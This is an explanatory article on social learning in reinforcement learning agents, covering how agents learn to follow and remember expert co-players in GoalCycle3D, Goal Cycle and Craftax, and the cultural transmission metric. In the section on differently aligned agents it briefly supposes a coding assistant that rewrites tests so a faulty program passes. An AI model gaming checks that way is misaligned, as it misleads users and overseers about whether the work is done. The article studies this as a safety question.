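# Social learning in reinforcement learning agents: how agents copy successful co-players, and what that means for safety

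## What does it mean for a learning agent to copy a co-player?

Social learning is learning from the behaviour of other agents as well as from one's own trial and error. Biologists and psychologists have long studied it in fish, birds, monkeys and people. Artificial intelligence researchers now study it in reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Some of these agents learn to watch others in their environment, follow those that do well and repeat what they did. Copying spares an agent a lot of exploration, but it also makes the agent's behaviour depend on others, whose skill and aims may differ from its own.

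GoalCycle3D, a simulated world that Google DeepMind built, offers a simple example. An agent starts on bumpy ground among several coloured spheres, which it must enter in a repeating order. It gains a point for entering the next sphere in the order and loses a point for entering a wrong one. Nothing in the world displays the order, but another player already knows it. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) drew a new order at random for each run and accepted it in either direction, so a random guess at the order of *n* spheres is right with probability 2/(*n* − 1)!. That is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. Still frames in an earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), show a trained agent finding a human player, following the human from sphere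 to sphere, and keeping to the same path once the human has gone.

The human in this scene is a co-player, another agent that acts in the same environment and has its own reward. An expert is a co-player that already performs the task well, whether or not it intends to teach.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning treats such a scene as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The agent among the spheres observes what each ray of a simulated laser scanner hits, how far away it is and, for spheres, the colour. Its actions are to move, turn, jump and crouch. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

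An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions along the way. The introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of how an episode may end, such as when a robot falls over or a drone's battery runs out. The agent tries to maximise the reward it can expect over the whole future, not just at the next step. In the usual formula, a reward *t* steps further ahead counts γ^*t* times as much, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

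An environment is partially observable when the agent's current observation leaves out something that matters for its choice. Here, obstacles hide some of the spheres, and no single scanner reading shows the correct order, so the agent needs memory. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent has an internal state *z*ₜ and uses its policy π to choose an action *a*ₜ = π(*z*ₜ). After receiving a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁, it updates its internal state to *z*ₜ₊₁ = SU(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁), where SU stands for "state update".

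Both the weights and the memory *z* of such an agent can change. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network responds to any input, and during training an algorithm adjusts them so that actions that led to reward become more likely. At test time the developers hold the weights fixed, and only the memory changes. The agent can still find out the order of the spheres in a world it has never encountered, because its weights hold a general procedure, roughly "follow the co-player and keep track of where it goes", and its memory holds the order that applies in the current episode. *The SocialAI school*, a set of test environments that draws on developmental psychology, calls this "social meta-learning", meaning that the agent acquires a way of learning from others through changes to its weights and uses it within the episode.

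Partial observability also explains why an agent benefits from watching another. The 2022 version of the DeepMind work includes a short proof that an expert's movements add no information if the agent sees the complete state of its environment, keeps a separate table entry for every state, and receives rewards that the expert's behaviour does not affect. The state then already determines what each action will earn, so training on reward does not favour attention to the expert. In the sphere task, the order is hidden from the agent but the expert's path reveals it, so an agent that attends to the path earns more.

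### Four things that go by the name of copying

Imitation learning, the oldest form of copying in engineering, trains a policy on a curated set of recorded demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in response to each observation. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the developer must pick the task, find and instrument the experts, and collect the data. The resulting policy learns only from what the recordings contain. A small error takes it into a situation that no demonstrator recorded, where further errors are more likely, so the errors compound. Policy distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, belongs to the same family because its copying also happens only during training. For the rest of the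 subject, imitation learning is useful mainly as a standard of comparison.

The agent in the opening scene instead follows a co-player within an episode, with fixed weights and no recording, and it may never have met that expert before. Nobody instructs it to copy. Ndousse and colleagues, whose flat grid task Goal Cycle was the model for the world of spheres, stress that an agent can also learn to stop following a co-player when following brings low reward, which pure imitation learning does not allow. Social learning becomes cultural transmission if the agent retains the behaviour and uses it after the demonstrator has left. Most of the reinforcement learning questions concern this kind of copying: why it arises, how long an agent remembers a route, how it picks a co-player to follow, and what it does when that co-player is wrong.

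An agent can also copy a co-player without watching it act. It compares its payoff with the co-player's and, if the co-player does better, adopts the co-player's entire strategy. Evolutionary game theory models populations this way, with strategies spreading because the agents that hold them earn more. Developers do something similar when they train many neural networks in parallel and overwrite the weights of a low-scoring network with those of a high-scoring one. Copying weights transfers everything the network does, including behaviour that the score never measured, whereas a strategy in a game-theoretic model may be as simple as "always cooperate". Analyses of how harmful behaviour could spread through a whole population rely largely on this kind of copying, because the mathematics of populations assumes it.

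Finally, a language model can copy from text. It reads a record of what its peers did and what rewards they got, and the record influences what it does next, again without any change to its weights. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) introduces two settings of this kind. In the simpler one, ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown average rewards, and before each choice an agent may look up one peer's last choice and the reward it brought. In the richer one, the agents write and revise "skill files", which are written procedures that a model reads when it solves a task. An agent that observes a peer gets the file the peer just used and the resulting reward. Each agent pursues its own reward, and nobody tells it to cooperate or share. The language model's task is easier than the sphere agent's in one respect, because it sees the peer's reward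 as a number, while the sphere agent sees only where the other goes. The question of whether AI assistants pick up misconduct from one another concerns copying from text.

### Whom to copy

An animal that copies avoids having to search for itself, but it adds nothing to what the group knows. Copiers do well while they are rare, because most of the animals they copy have learned from their own experience. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy one another, their information becomes outdated, and they end up doing no better than animals that learn alone. Jha and colleagues observed part of this in language models. In populations of OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B, in 93.2% of comparable cases, the option an agent copied was better than the best it had found alone, but these populations tried far fewer options than populations without access to peers.

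Theory therefore predicts that animals should be selective about when they copy and whom. The rules for *when* include copying if one's own behaviour has stopped working, if learning alone takes a lot of effort or is dangerous, or if one is uncertain. Rats, for example, pay more attention to what other rats have eaten when the foods are new to them. Three of the rules for *whom* matter most for artificial agents.

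Success-based copying means copying a behaviour because those who show it obtain higher payoffs. The learner needs a success cue, a visible sign of how well another is doing. In an animal this might be good health, and in an artificial agent it might be a score or a colour that changes with reward. Bats that have failed to find food, for example, follow bats that found some earlier. In one version of the rule, learners always switch to whatever seems to have given someone else a higher payoff. If payoffs depend partly on luck, a population that does this can end up with the option that has the lowest average payoff. A more cautious version, proportional imitation, makes the probability of switching proportional to how much better the other did. In game-theoretic models, it leads the population to the best option.

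Prestige is an indirect cue of success. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue that people who wanted to learn from the most successful had reason to flatter and defer to them in return for time in their company. Once such deference was common, a newcomer could see who received it and copy that person without having seen them succeed. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige, which is deference given freely, from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it.

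Conformity is copying a behaviour because many others show it, regardless of the reward it brings. Biologists use the word more strictly. If six out of ten individuals show a behaviour, a conformist adopts it with a probability above 60%. Many animal studies don't meet this definition because they show only that a behaviour becomes more attractive as more individuals adopt it. Even this weaker tendency can leave animals worse off. Guppies will take a long, tiring route to food if the rest of the shoal does, although a guppy on its own soon learns the short one.

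Animals may also favour kin, familiar companions or elders, and *Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) counts at least 25 such rules documented in the literature. *Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that individuals change their rules with age, experience and circumstances, may use several at once, and may produce a pattern in the population that does not match what any of them is doing. Barfuss and colleagues derive the rules from reward alone. In their model, one agent gets a noisy signal about which of two actions is correct, and a second agent gets its own signal and also sees what the first one chose. Learners that start with no rule for copying arrive at rules such as "copy when uncertain", and get up to 14% more reward than learners on their own. The model is very small, but the result is directly relevant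 to reinforcement learning, where developers usually supply a reward and leave the rule for copying to emerge.

### Actions, strategies and goals

Learners also differ in how much they copy. Suppose the expert turns left to reach the red sphere, then visits blue, green and yellow. A learner that copies the *action* also turns left. A learner that copies the *strategy* visits the spheres in the same order, wherever they are. A learner that copies the *goal* would pursue the same outcome as the expert, possibly in a different way. Psychologists make a similar distinction. *Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans* (2025) reserves "imitation" for reproducing body movements and uses "goal emulation" when the observer learns what an action is for.

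It is often hard to tell from behaviour which of these has happened. Bhoopchand and colleagues say they do not know whether their agent memorises a path or the order of the spheres. They propose testing this by moving the spheres when the expert leaves but keeping their order the same. An agent that had memorised the path would then walk to where the spheres used to be. It is even harder to tell whether a learner has copied a goal, because an expert and a learner with the same reward rule pursue the same outcome before any copying begins. A learner can also pick up something more general than the expert's movements without working out the expert's goal. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) simulates learners that watch an expert search for rewards in a grid of rooms but do not try to infer its goal. The study examines how they can still gain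 a sense of which places are valuable, and of how one place leads to another, that helps them in new conditions.

Whether an agent copies a co-player's actions or its goals affects how widely a bad example can influence its behaviour. A copied action may be useless as soon as the situation changes, whereas a copied goal would keep influencing behaviour in situations the co-player never faced. An agent that follows a co-player's path in the world of spheres does not acquire the co-player's reward, because its own points still come from the environment. A network that copies another's weights gets its actions, its strategies and anything in it that functions as a goal.

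### Differently aligned agents

Agents are differently aligned if they share a world but not a reward. When agents earn points by visiting spheres in a certain order, a co-player might be rewarded for a different order than the learner, and a learner that followed it would lose points at nearly every step. In the experiments of Ndousse and colleagues, the difference is milder because the same reward rule applies to every agent, though each collects only its own reward. The expert gains nothing when a novice succeeds, but its route is still worth following.

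Agents with identical rewards can also differ in how closely they follow their designers' intentions. For example, two coding assistants might both earn reward when a program passes its tests. One repairs the program, while the other rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes. Both receive the same score, but rewriting the tests is misaligned behaviour, meaning that it departs from what the agent's designers or users intend.

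When agents copy the co-players that obtain the most reward, do they also adopt behaviour that is mistaken, harmful or contrary to their designers' intent? Can developers keep the benefits of copying while making sure that agents stop following a co-player they should not follow?

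## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning fail to produce copying, and what produces it?

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can fail to produce copying even when copying would increase an agent's reward. An agent that cannot see the order of the spheres gets more reward if it follows a co-player that knows it, and early experiments in simple mazes suggested that agents could learn to do this from reward alone. But in tasks where reward is harder to obtain, agents trained with standard algorithms made no use of the experts beside them. Copying appeared only after researchers changed both the network and the training environment.

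### Following a teacher through a maze

Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019; first circulated in 2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, put a learner in a small two-room world with a scripted expert called the teacher. In each episode, one of the eight corners was the goal. The teacher knew the goal and went straight to it, then reappeared at a random spot and showed the way again. The learner earned reward only for reaching the goal, with no bonus for following the teacher, and nothing in its network marked the teacher as another agent. It trained with A3C, a standard algorithm of the time that learns a policy together with an estimate of future reward.

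The experiment varied whether the learner could see the goal and whether it could see the teacher. When the goal was visible, the teacher did not affect the learner's final performance or learning speed. When the goal was hidden, the best a learner could do alone was to tour all the corners. A learner with a teacher did no better at first, but later in training it began to use the teacher's movements and needed far fewer steps. The benefit grew as Borsa and colleagues added a third and fourth room. In the largest of these worlds, lone learners with a hidden goal sometimes failed to finish, while a learner that had practised with a teacher in the smaller worlds succeeded almost from the start.

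These learners saw the whole map from above. Others saw only a window about the size of one room, so they had to keep the teacher in view. They learned to find the teacher, stay as close to it as possible and follow it to the goal. With no further training, this behaviour also worked in a world of nine rooms with goals they had never encountered. Learners did not need the same body as the teacher. When Borsa and colleagues gave a learner four diagonal moves that the teacher lacked, it used them more than half the time, so it followed the teacher's route without copying each move. In a physics simulation, a four-legged learner reached its first rewards much sooner with a rolling ball as its teacher, although learners without a teacher eventually did just as well.

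Ndousse and colleagues later summarised this work as showing that novices outperform solitary learners only when the expert uses information hidden from them. That describes the two-room results well, but another of its experiments complicates it. Two fruits looked identical to both agents, though one was worth 1 point and the other −0.1 points. The teacher knew no more than the learner and chose at random, but after eating it briefly turned red or white, depending on the fruit. A learner with memory came to wait for the teacher to eat, watch for the colour and go directly to the good fruit. The teacher produced the useful information by trying a fruit where the learner could see the result.

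In a related test, the fruit that rewarded the teacher penalised the learner, which learned to head for the opposite fruit. These agents had therefore learned from reward to use the teacher as a source of information, and following it was one way to do that.

### When an expert has nothing to add

The teacher's uselessness in the visible-goal condition fits the proof in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* that an expert adds nothing for an agent that sees everything and keeps a separate table entry for every state. The proof is in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Divide the state of the world into two parts. Let *x* be the expert's position and movements, and let *e* be everything else, including the agent's own position and the location of the goal. The agent sees both parts in full. The value *Q* of an action *a* is the reward the agent can expect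 if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible:

*Q*(*e*, *x*, *a*) = *r*(*e*, *a*) + γ · E[max *Q*(*e*′, *x*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, a prime marks the next time step, the maximum is over the next action *a*′, and E is the average over what may happen next. By assumption, the expert affects neither the agent's reward nor the rest of the world, so *r* and *e*′ depend only on *e* and *a*. A function *Q* that does not depend on *x* therefore satisfies the equation. When γ is below 1, this is the only solution, so the best action in a given *e* is the same wherever the expert goes.

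The table matters because a neural network has far fewer weights than there are states, so it has to treat many states alike. The expert's movements could then serve as a shorthand for features that are visible but hard to work out. A table has a separate entry for each state, so this shorthand wouldn't help.

The proof does not apply if the agent sees only part of *e* or uses a neural network. In the first case, the expert's movements may reveal the rest of *e*, as they did in the mazes. In the second, the expert's movements may help even when everything is visible. Both conditions hold in DeepMind's world of spheres. Neither condition guarantees copying, because something in the agent's training must still lead it to connect the expert's behaviour with its own reward.

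### Why an unrewarded demonstration leaves no trace

Ndousse and colleagues asked what happens when the expert has no privileged information and differs from the novice only in skill. They start with a thought experiment in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and go through it to a goal, with no reward until it gets there. There are plenty of keys, and the door closes behind whoever uses it, so an expert's success doesn't make the task easier for anyone else. But the expert can still show the novice an open door (state *s̃*), which random exploration would rarely produce.

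Many reinforcement learning algorithms are policy-gradient methods. They run an episode, add up the rewards that followed each action and shift the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The direction of the shift is

∇*J*(θ) = Σₜ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) · *R*ₜ

where θ stands for the weights, *J* for the total reward the agent can expect, and π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) for the probability that the policy gives to action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each weight. The last factor is the discounted reward after step *t*, *R*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + … up to the end of the episode.

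Suppose the novice watches the expert open the door but does not reach the goal itself in that episode. Every reward is 0, so every *R*ₜ is 0. Each term in the sum is multiplied by *R*ₜ, so every term is 0, including the one for the moment when the door opened. The weights do not change, and the novice learns nothing from the demonstration.

Q-learning, the other main family of methods, estimates the value of each action and moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It does slightly better for a short time. A new network produces small random values, say ε₂ for the present state and ε₁ for the next one, and training reduces the squared error (0 + γε₁ − ε₂)². This ties the two estimates together, so the network picks up a little about which states follow which. But as long as no reward arrives, repeated updates drive all the values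 towards zero. When the novice then sees the open door, the target for its value is

*Q*(*s̃*, *a*) = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) = 0 + γ · 0 = 0

A network that outputs zero for everything already meets this target. Because there is no error to correct, training does not teach the network to represent the open door or the steps that led to it.

The novice cannot avoid the problem by copying the expert's actions directly, because it never receives them as actions and sees only movement in part of the scene. To learn how the expert behaves, it has to learn how one observation leads to the next, and in both derivations only reward could train it to do that.

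This need not conflict with the maze results of Borsa and colleagues. A learner that toured the corners of those mazes would eventually find the goal, so it had rewards to learn from, and it got them sooner when it happened to follow the teacher. The derivation applies to tasks in which the learner never reaches the goal by itself.

### Adding a loss for prediction

To supply the missing signal, Ndousse and colleagues gave the network a second thing to learn. Extra layers take the network's internal encoding of the current observation, together with the agent's action, and output a predicted image of the next observation, *ŝ*ₜ₊₁. Training then reduces the average absolute difference between the prediction and what the agent actually observes next:

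*L* = (1/*T*) Σₜ |*s*ₜ₊₁ − *ŝ*ₜ₊₁|

A loss is a quantity that training reduces, and an auxiliary loss is one that developers add alongside the main objective. With this auxiliary loss, the episode with the open door changes the weights even if no reward arrives, because training corrects any error in the network's prediction of the door opening. The correction also changes the earlier layers, which the policy shares, so the policy now uses an encoding that includes the door and the expert. To predict the next image well, the network must predict where the expert will go, although no labels mark which pixels belong to an agent.

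Unlike behavioural cloning, the prediction loss affects only what the network represents, and the agent still learns which actions to take from reward. For the main objective, Ndousse and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The network had a memory and about 670,000 weights, which made it small enough to train on a desktop computer.

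### Goal Cycle

They then built Goal Cycle, an environment in which agents exploring alone risk large penalties. It is a 13 by 13 grid with three goal tiles and some obstacles, all placed at random at the start of each episode. An agent sees only a 7 by 7 section of the grid. It gets +1 for the first goal tile it enters and +1 for each later tile it enters in the correct order, but loses 1.5 for a wrong one. The tiles look identical, and the order isn't shown. Agents change colour as they collect reward, so novices can see which agents are succeeding.

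The penalty discourages beginners from guessing. Three tiles can form only two cycles, so an agent that has entered its first tile has an even chance of guessing the next one correctly. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.5, so guessing loses 0.25 points on average. It is worthwhile only for an agent that can remember the result and use it to complete many more laps. A beginner cannot do this yet, so it does better by stopping after one tile and keeping its point.

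The experts did not know the order in advance and had to find it by trial and error in every episode. Even they could not learn the task at the full penalty from the start, so Ndousse and colleagues trained them with a low penalty first and gradually raised it. In most experiments, the novice shared the grid with two such experts.

Ndousse and colleagues ran each version of the training with five seeds, each giving different random starting weights and worlds. Novices that trained alone with the prediction loss all learned to stop after the first tile, for a return of 1. Novices that trained with experts present but used plain PPO did the same in all five runs. Novices that had both the experts and the prediction loss got past the first tile, and many of them reached the experts' level.

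In a further comparison, a reconstruction loss replaced the prediction loss, training the network to reproduce the *current* observation. The network must then represent the expert's position but does not have to anticipate its movements. Reconstruction also helped novices learn from experts, though less than prediction did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the network encode what is in view, with a further gain from modelling how it changes.

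The zero-gradient derivation does not strictly cover Goal Cycle, because the first tile always brings a reward, but the agents get stuck in a similar way. PPO compares the reward that followed an action with the reward the network predicted. Once every episode brings 1 point and the network predicts 1 point, the difference is zero and the policy gets no learning signal, whatever nearby experts do.

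Some novices reached or passed the experts' level, while others never learned the task. Ndousse and colleagues gave no confidence intervals because an average would have described neither group. The experiment is good evidence that the method can work, but it leaves the success rate uncertain. According to the main text, most runs with the prediction loss beat the experts' score, but a figure caption gives the number as four out of five and attributes it to the reconstruction loss. Even if four out of five is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

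The penalty also mattered. When Ndousse and colleagues set it to zero, novices had little reason to rely on the experts and learned to solve the task by themselves, much as the experts had. This matches one of the rules for when animals copy.

### Three unfamiliar environments

If a novice has learned to use experts, and not just to solve Goal Cycle, the skill should carry over to other tasks. Ndousse and colleagues tested this by putting novices, without further training, in three new tasks alongside experts that knew each one. The first was Goal Cycle with four tiles, which can form six cycles. The others, Four Rooms and Maze, were larger grids with a single goal and walls that could hide it.

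Agents trained alone did badly, and so did imitation learners, which Ndousse and colleagues trained by behavioural cloning on recordings of the three-tile experts. The imitation learners saw the experts' own observations and actions, which the novices never did, yet they scored below the original experts in all three environments. The original experts transferred poorly to Maze and to the four-tile environment, where they repeatedly entered the wrong tile and ended with large negative scores. In both environments, the social learners outperformed the experts they had first learned from.

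The social learners could use the new experts, while the other agents had never learned to follow anyone. The comparison is fair because following is the ability under test. It shows that the social learners had learned something general about following a guide, but not that they are better at mazes.

### Letting the expert pay, and coming to depend on it

In the original task, novices could beat the experts they followed. At the start of an episode, the novice held back and watched while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for wrong guesses. Once the expert had found the order, the novice followed it around the cycle. Both then earned the same points per lap, but the novice had avoided the penalties. The learner used the same strategy with the two fruits. The novice's higher score therefore partly reflects free-riding, since the novice would lose its advantage if everyone waited.

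The strategy can also make the novice dependent on experts. Ndousse and colleagues followed one run and regularly tested the novice with and without experts. Early in training, it explored for itself and did reasonably well alone. After about 500,000 episodes, its score with experts kept rising while its score alone fell. It had stopped exploring when no expert was present. This was a cautious choice given the penalty for wrong tiles, but it left the novice unable to do a task it could once do alone.

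Borsa and colleagues had seen the same thing in their mazes. When they removed the teacher, the learner went to a goal only if it could see one. Otherwise it stayed in the room where it started and waited for the teacher to appear, even in a maze it had crossed many times. It had never needed to learn the layout because it had always had someone to follow.

Both groups solved the problem by withholding the expert during part of training. Borsa and colleagues hid the teacher with 25% probability at first, then raised this to 50% after 250,000 steps, then to 75% and finally to 100%. By the end, the learner could find its way through the maze alone. After about 500,000 episodes, Ndousse and colleagues left their novice alone in 75% of the remaining episodes and included experts in the other 25%. The novice recovered its ability to solve the three-tile task alone and could still follow experts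 when they were there, including in the four-tile version.

This novice also did better alone than agents that had trained alone from the beginning. Those agents had never got past the first tile, so more solo practice only reinforced stopping there. The experts had shown the novice that continuing could be rewarding, and solo episodes then gave it a reason to learn to continue without them. Ndousse and colleagues showed this for a single seed and did not compare different mixes, so their result does not show that 75% is the best mix.

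### Tests in richer worlds

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested the need for an auxiliary loss in a more demanding setting, DeepMind's world of spheres, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and continuous movement in three dimensions. They used a narrower version, which they call an attention loss, that trains the network to predict only where the co-player is relative to the agent. A sensor supplies the correct answer during training, but the agent never receives the sensor's output, so the developers can switch it off afterwards. The loss is zero whenever the agent is alone.

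Over ten seeds, agents without the attention loss scored zero on average, even though they had an expert to follow. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe them as treating other agents as background noise. Agents with the same algorithm and a memory but no expert also scored zero, because they learned to avoid the spheres altogether, much as the lone novices in Goal Cycle learned to stop after one tile. These results are stronger evidence than the five runs in the grid, and they come from a separate team.

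Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that an agent might not need the loss in a simple enough environment, where the expert stands out from everything else, or with a more powerful learning algorithm. The mazes of Borsa and colleagues seem to be an example of the first case, since learners there came to follow the teacher with A3C alone.

A later test, in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025), had a different outcome. The paper introduced Multi-Agent Craftax, a survival game in the style of Minecraft. Each agent tries to complete as many of 22 achievements as possible, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe, while it looks for food and water and fights off monsters. Ye and colleagues placed a new learner among experts already trained in the game, and compared learners that could see the experts with learners that could not.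 The experts were active in both cases, so any tools they left behind helped all learners equally.

Learners did no better when they could see the experts. Those that could not see them completed 15.44 achievements per episode on average. Those that could see them completed 14.44 with plain PPO and 15.44 with an auxiliary loss modelled on the one from Goal Cycle. Ye and colleagues also calculated DeepMind's cultural transmission score, which is near 0 if an expert makes no difference and near 1 if the learner matches the expert and continues to do so after the expert leaves. The score was −0.056 without the auxiliary loss and −0.010 with it. Both are indistinguishable from zero, given margins of error of about 0.08.

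Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from this. The experts averaged only 15.84 achievements, and a learner that ignored them came within half an achievement of that, so it had little to gain by copying. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, lone agents could not get past the first tile. The auxiliary loss also differed, since it covered only the other players and not the learner's surroundings. Ye and colleagues had found that predicting the surroundings as well made agents perform significantly worse. They checked that the loss was working, and in their example the network predicted roughly where another agent would move next. A network can evidently learn to predict its co-players without the policy using those predictions.

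Agents did benefit from each other in another way, by using crafting tables that others had built. In separate runs where four novices learned together without experts, agents that used a table used another agent's more than 90% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the four agents' tables, the figure would have been 75%. An agent that uses an existing table doesn't have to collect wood to build one, whether or not it saw anyone build that table. Better results in a shared world are therefore not enough to show that agents have learned by watching.

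Ye and colleagues suspect that distance was the main obstacle to copying. Agents in the game drifted apart as they trained, and an agent that rarely sees co-players can learn little from a loss based on predicting visible ones. To test this, they gave agents a bonus for staying within view of one another. The agents learned to follow each other around, but they completed fewer achievements and received less reward from the game itself. Ye and colleagues attribute this to staying close taking time away from exploring and gathering resources, while agents trained with current methods do not learn from their neighbours fast enough to make up for it.

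## How do agents retain a copied route and pass it on?

An agent that can copy an expert only while the expert is in view can't follow the route once the expert leaves. The agents trained by Borsa and colleagues and by Ndousse and colleagues could follow a co-player, and with enough solo practice they learned to manage without one. But neither team produced an agent that could watch an expert take a new route, lose sight of the expert, and then repeat the route in the same episode without any change to its weights. Bhoopchand and colleagues built such an agent in GoalCycle3D, the world of coloured spheres. Later researchers asked whether agents can pass on what they have retained, and whether the next generation can improve on it.

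### What there is to remember

The chance of guessing a correct order falls quickly with each extra sphere. After the first of *n* spheres, an agent can visit the others in (*n* − 1)! orders. Only two of these, the one drawn for the episode and its reverse, earn points throughout. The chance is therefore 2 in 6 with four spheres, 2 in 24 with five and 2 in 120 with six.

The first sphere an agent enters always earns a point. After a mistake, the game treats the wrong sphere as a new starting point, so the agent can pick up the order from there. Re-entering the sphere it has just left earns nothing. An agent that remembers only part of the order therefore earns some points, but not many. When Bhoopchand and colleagues had a scripted player circle through three of four spheres, making one mistake per lap, it averaged 8.6 points, compared with 20.4 for the full cycle. In a game with five spheres,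 leaving out one sphere cut the average from 23.5 to 12.6.

### Measuring cultural transmission

A high score does not show that an agent has learned anything from an expert, because it might have found the order alone. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore compare the agent's scores in three versions of the same task. The expert stays for the whole episode in one version (*A*_full), is absent throughout in another (*A*_solo) and leaves halfway through in the last (*A*_half). With *E* as the expert's own score, the cultural transmission metric is

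CT = ½ · (*A*_full − *A*_solo)/*E* + ½ · (*A*_half − *A*_solo)/*E*

The first half of the formula measures how much the agent gains from having an expert there. The second half measures how much of that gain is left if the expert goes away. Suppose the expert scores 20:

| Agent | Expert stays | No expert | Expert leaves halfway | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
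| Follows but forgets | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 16 | 0 | 14 | 0.75 |

The pure follower scores 0.75 because it gets the full value of the formula's first term and half of the second (½ · 20/20 + ½ · 10/20). The last row shows a weakness that *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges: an agent that follows perfectly and forgets everything can get the same score as one that follows and remembers fairly well. A value near 0 is also ambiguous, because the agent may never need help or may fail with or without it. Readers need the raw scores as well to tell these cases apart.

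### The ingredients of the agent

Bhoopchand and colleagues named their agent MEDAL-ADR after the components of its training: memory, an expert, dropout of that expert, an attention loss and automatic domain randomisation.

The agent's memory is an LSTM, a common type of network that carries a set of numbers, here 512, from one time step to the next. The training algorithm runs it over stretches of 800 steps, long enough for the network to connect the expert's actions with much later rewards. The expert is a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the correct order. It heads for the centre of each sphere, although touching the edge is enough, so its route is good but not quite the shortest.

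Expert dropout hides the bot for parts of each episode. At every time step, the bot switches between visible and hidden with a small probability, initially 20/1800, so each visible or hidden period lasts 90 steps on average in an episode of 1,800. While the bot is hidden, only an agent that has stored the order keeps earning points. Earlier researchers had withheld the expert for entire episodes, which rewards an agent for coping alone but not for storing what it has just seen.

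The attention loss trains the network to predict where the co-player is, which makes the expert stand out from its surroundings. In tests reported in the 2022 version of the work, predicting the expert's current position worked better than predicting a past or future one.

Automatic domain randomisation makes the tasks more varied as the agent improves. If training always used the same world, the agent could memorise one good route and ignore the expert. Seven settings vary, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the speed of the bot and how often it disappears. Training draws each setting's value at random from a range. At regular intervals, the system tests the agent at the edge of a range. A CT above 0.85 there widens the range by one step, and a CT below 0.75 narrows it. The side of the world, for example, starts at 20 metres and can grow to 32, one metre at a time.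 Bhoopchand and colleagues base these decisions on CT rather than the agent's score, because large worlds lower the score by putting the spheres further apart.

Training took more than 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, or over a billion steps in total. Copying first appeared after about 100 hours, in small, simple worlds.

### What failed without each ingredient

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested which ingredients mattered by removing them and training each reduced agent with ten seeds. To remove memory, they replaced the LSTM with an ordinary network of the same size. The agents without memory scored zero, as did those without an expert or an attention loss. An agent without memory reacts only to its current observation, so it could in principle still have followed a visible expert, but it did not learn to do so.

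Removing dropout had a milder effect. The agent learned to follow faster than the full version did, but it did not learn to remember the route, and its CT was lower in both training and tests. When an expert is always present, the agent learns to follow sooner but has no reason to learn anything more.

Gradually widening the range of difficulty didn't affect whether copying emerged in simple worlds, but it was crucial in complex ones. An agent trained from the start on worlds as hard as those at the end of the curriculum hardly learned at all. Another agent, trained on a fixed mixture of easy and hard worlds, matched the agent trained with the full curriculum on only some tasks.

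Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the full list as a minimal set of ingredients, a description that holds for this task and learning algorithm. Their method also assumes that the first reward is easy to find, mistakes are reversible, episodes are short and the correct order does not change midway. They do not expect it to work unchanged where those assumptions fail.

### From following to independence

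The skill developed in stages during one training run in a small, empty world with four spheres and a fixed range of difficulty. At first the agent learned to move around and explored, but its score changed little. It then learned to follow the bot, and its CT rose to 0.75, the value for an agent that only follows. Next it began to remember the order of the spheres while the bot was hidden, and its CT approached 1.

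After that, the CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising. The agent had learned to try out spheres, work out the order from the points it gained and lost, and then complete the cycle more efficiently than the expert bot, so having the bot there no longer made a difference. Agents that never had an expert did not discover this method. Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that copying helped the agent learn this method, and that further reinforcement learning then enabled it to outperform the bot. The novices in Goal Cycle had followed a similar course.

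Agents did not become independent when the tasks kept getting harder. In a run where only the size of the world grew, the CT rose to nearly 1 and stayed above 0.7 until the end. Training with all seven settings varying made the final MEDAL-ADR agent very good at using experts but kept it dependent on them, and it cannot solve its task if no bot is there at the beginning. That may be acceptable to an engineer who wants a robot to learn from whoever is in the room, but the robot would be unable to do the task if nobody competent were there.

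### How well the agent copies

The most demanding test replaced the bot with a person. A member of the research team, who knew the correct order, played each test task alone, and the researchers replayed the recording beside the agent. In empty worlds with four spheres, the agent's CT reached 0.85, although it had trained only with a bot and never on games with four spheres. Its CT was lower with five spheres. The test used only one person, whose recorded movements could not respond to the agent, so it gives little evidence of how the agent would cope with a range of people.

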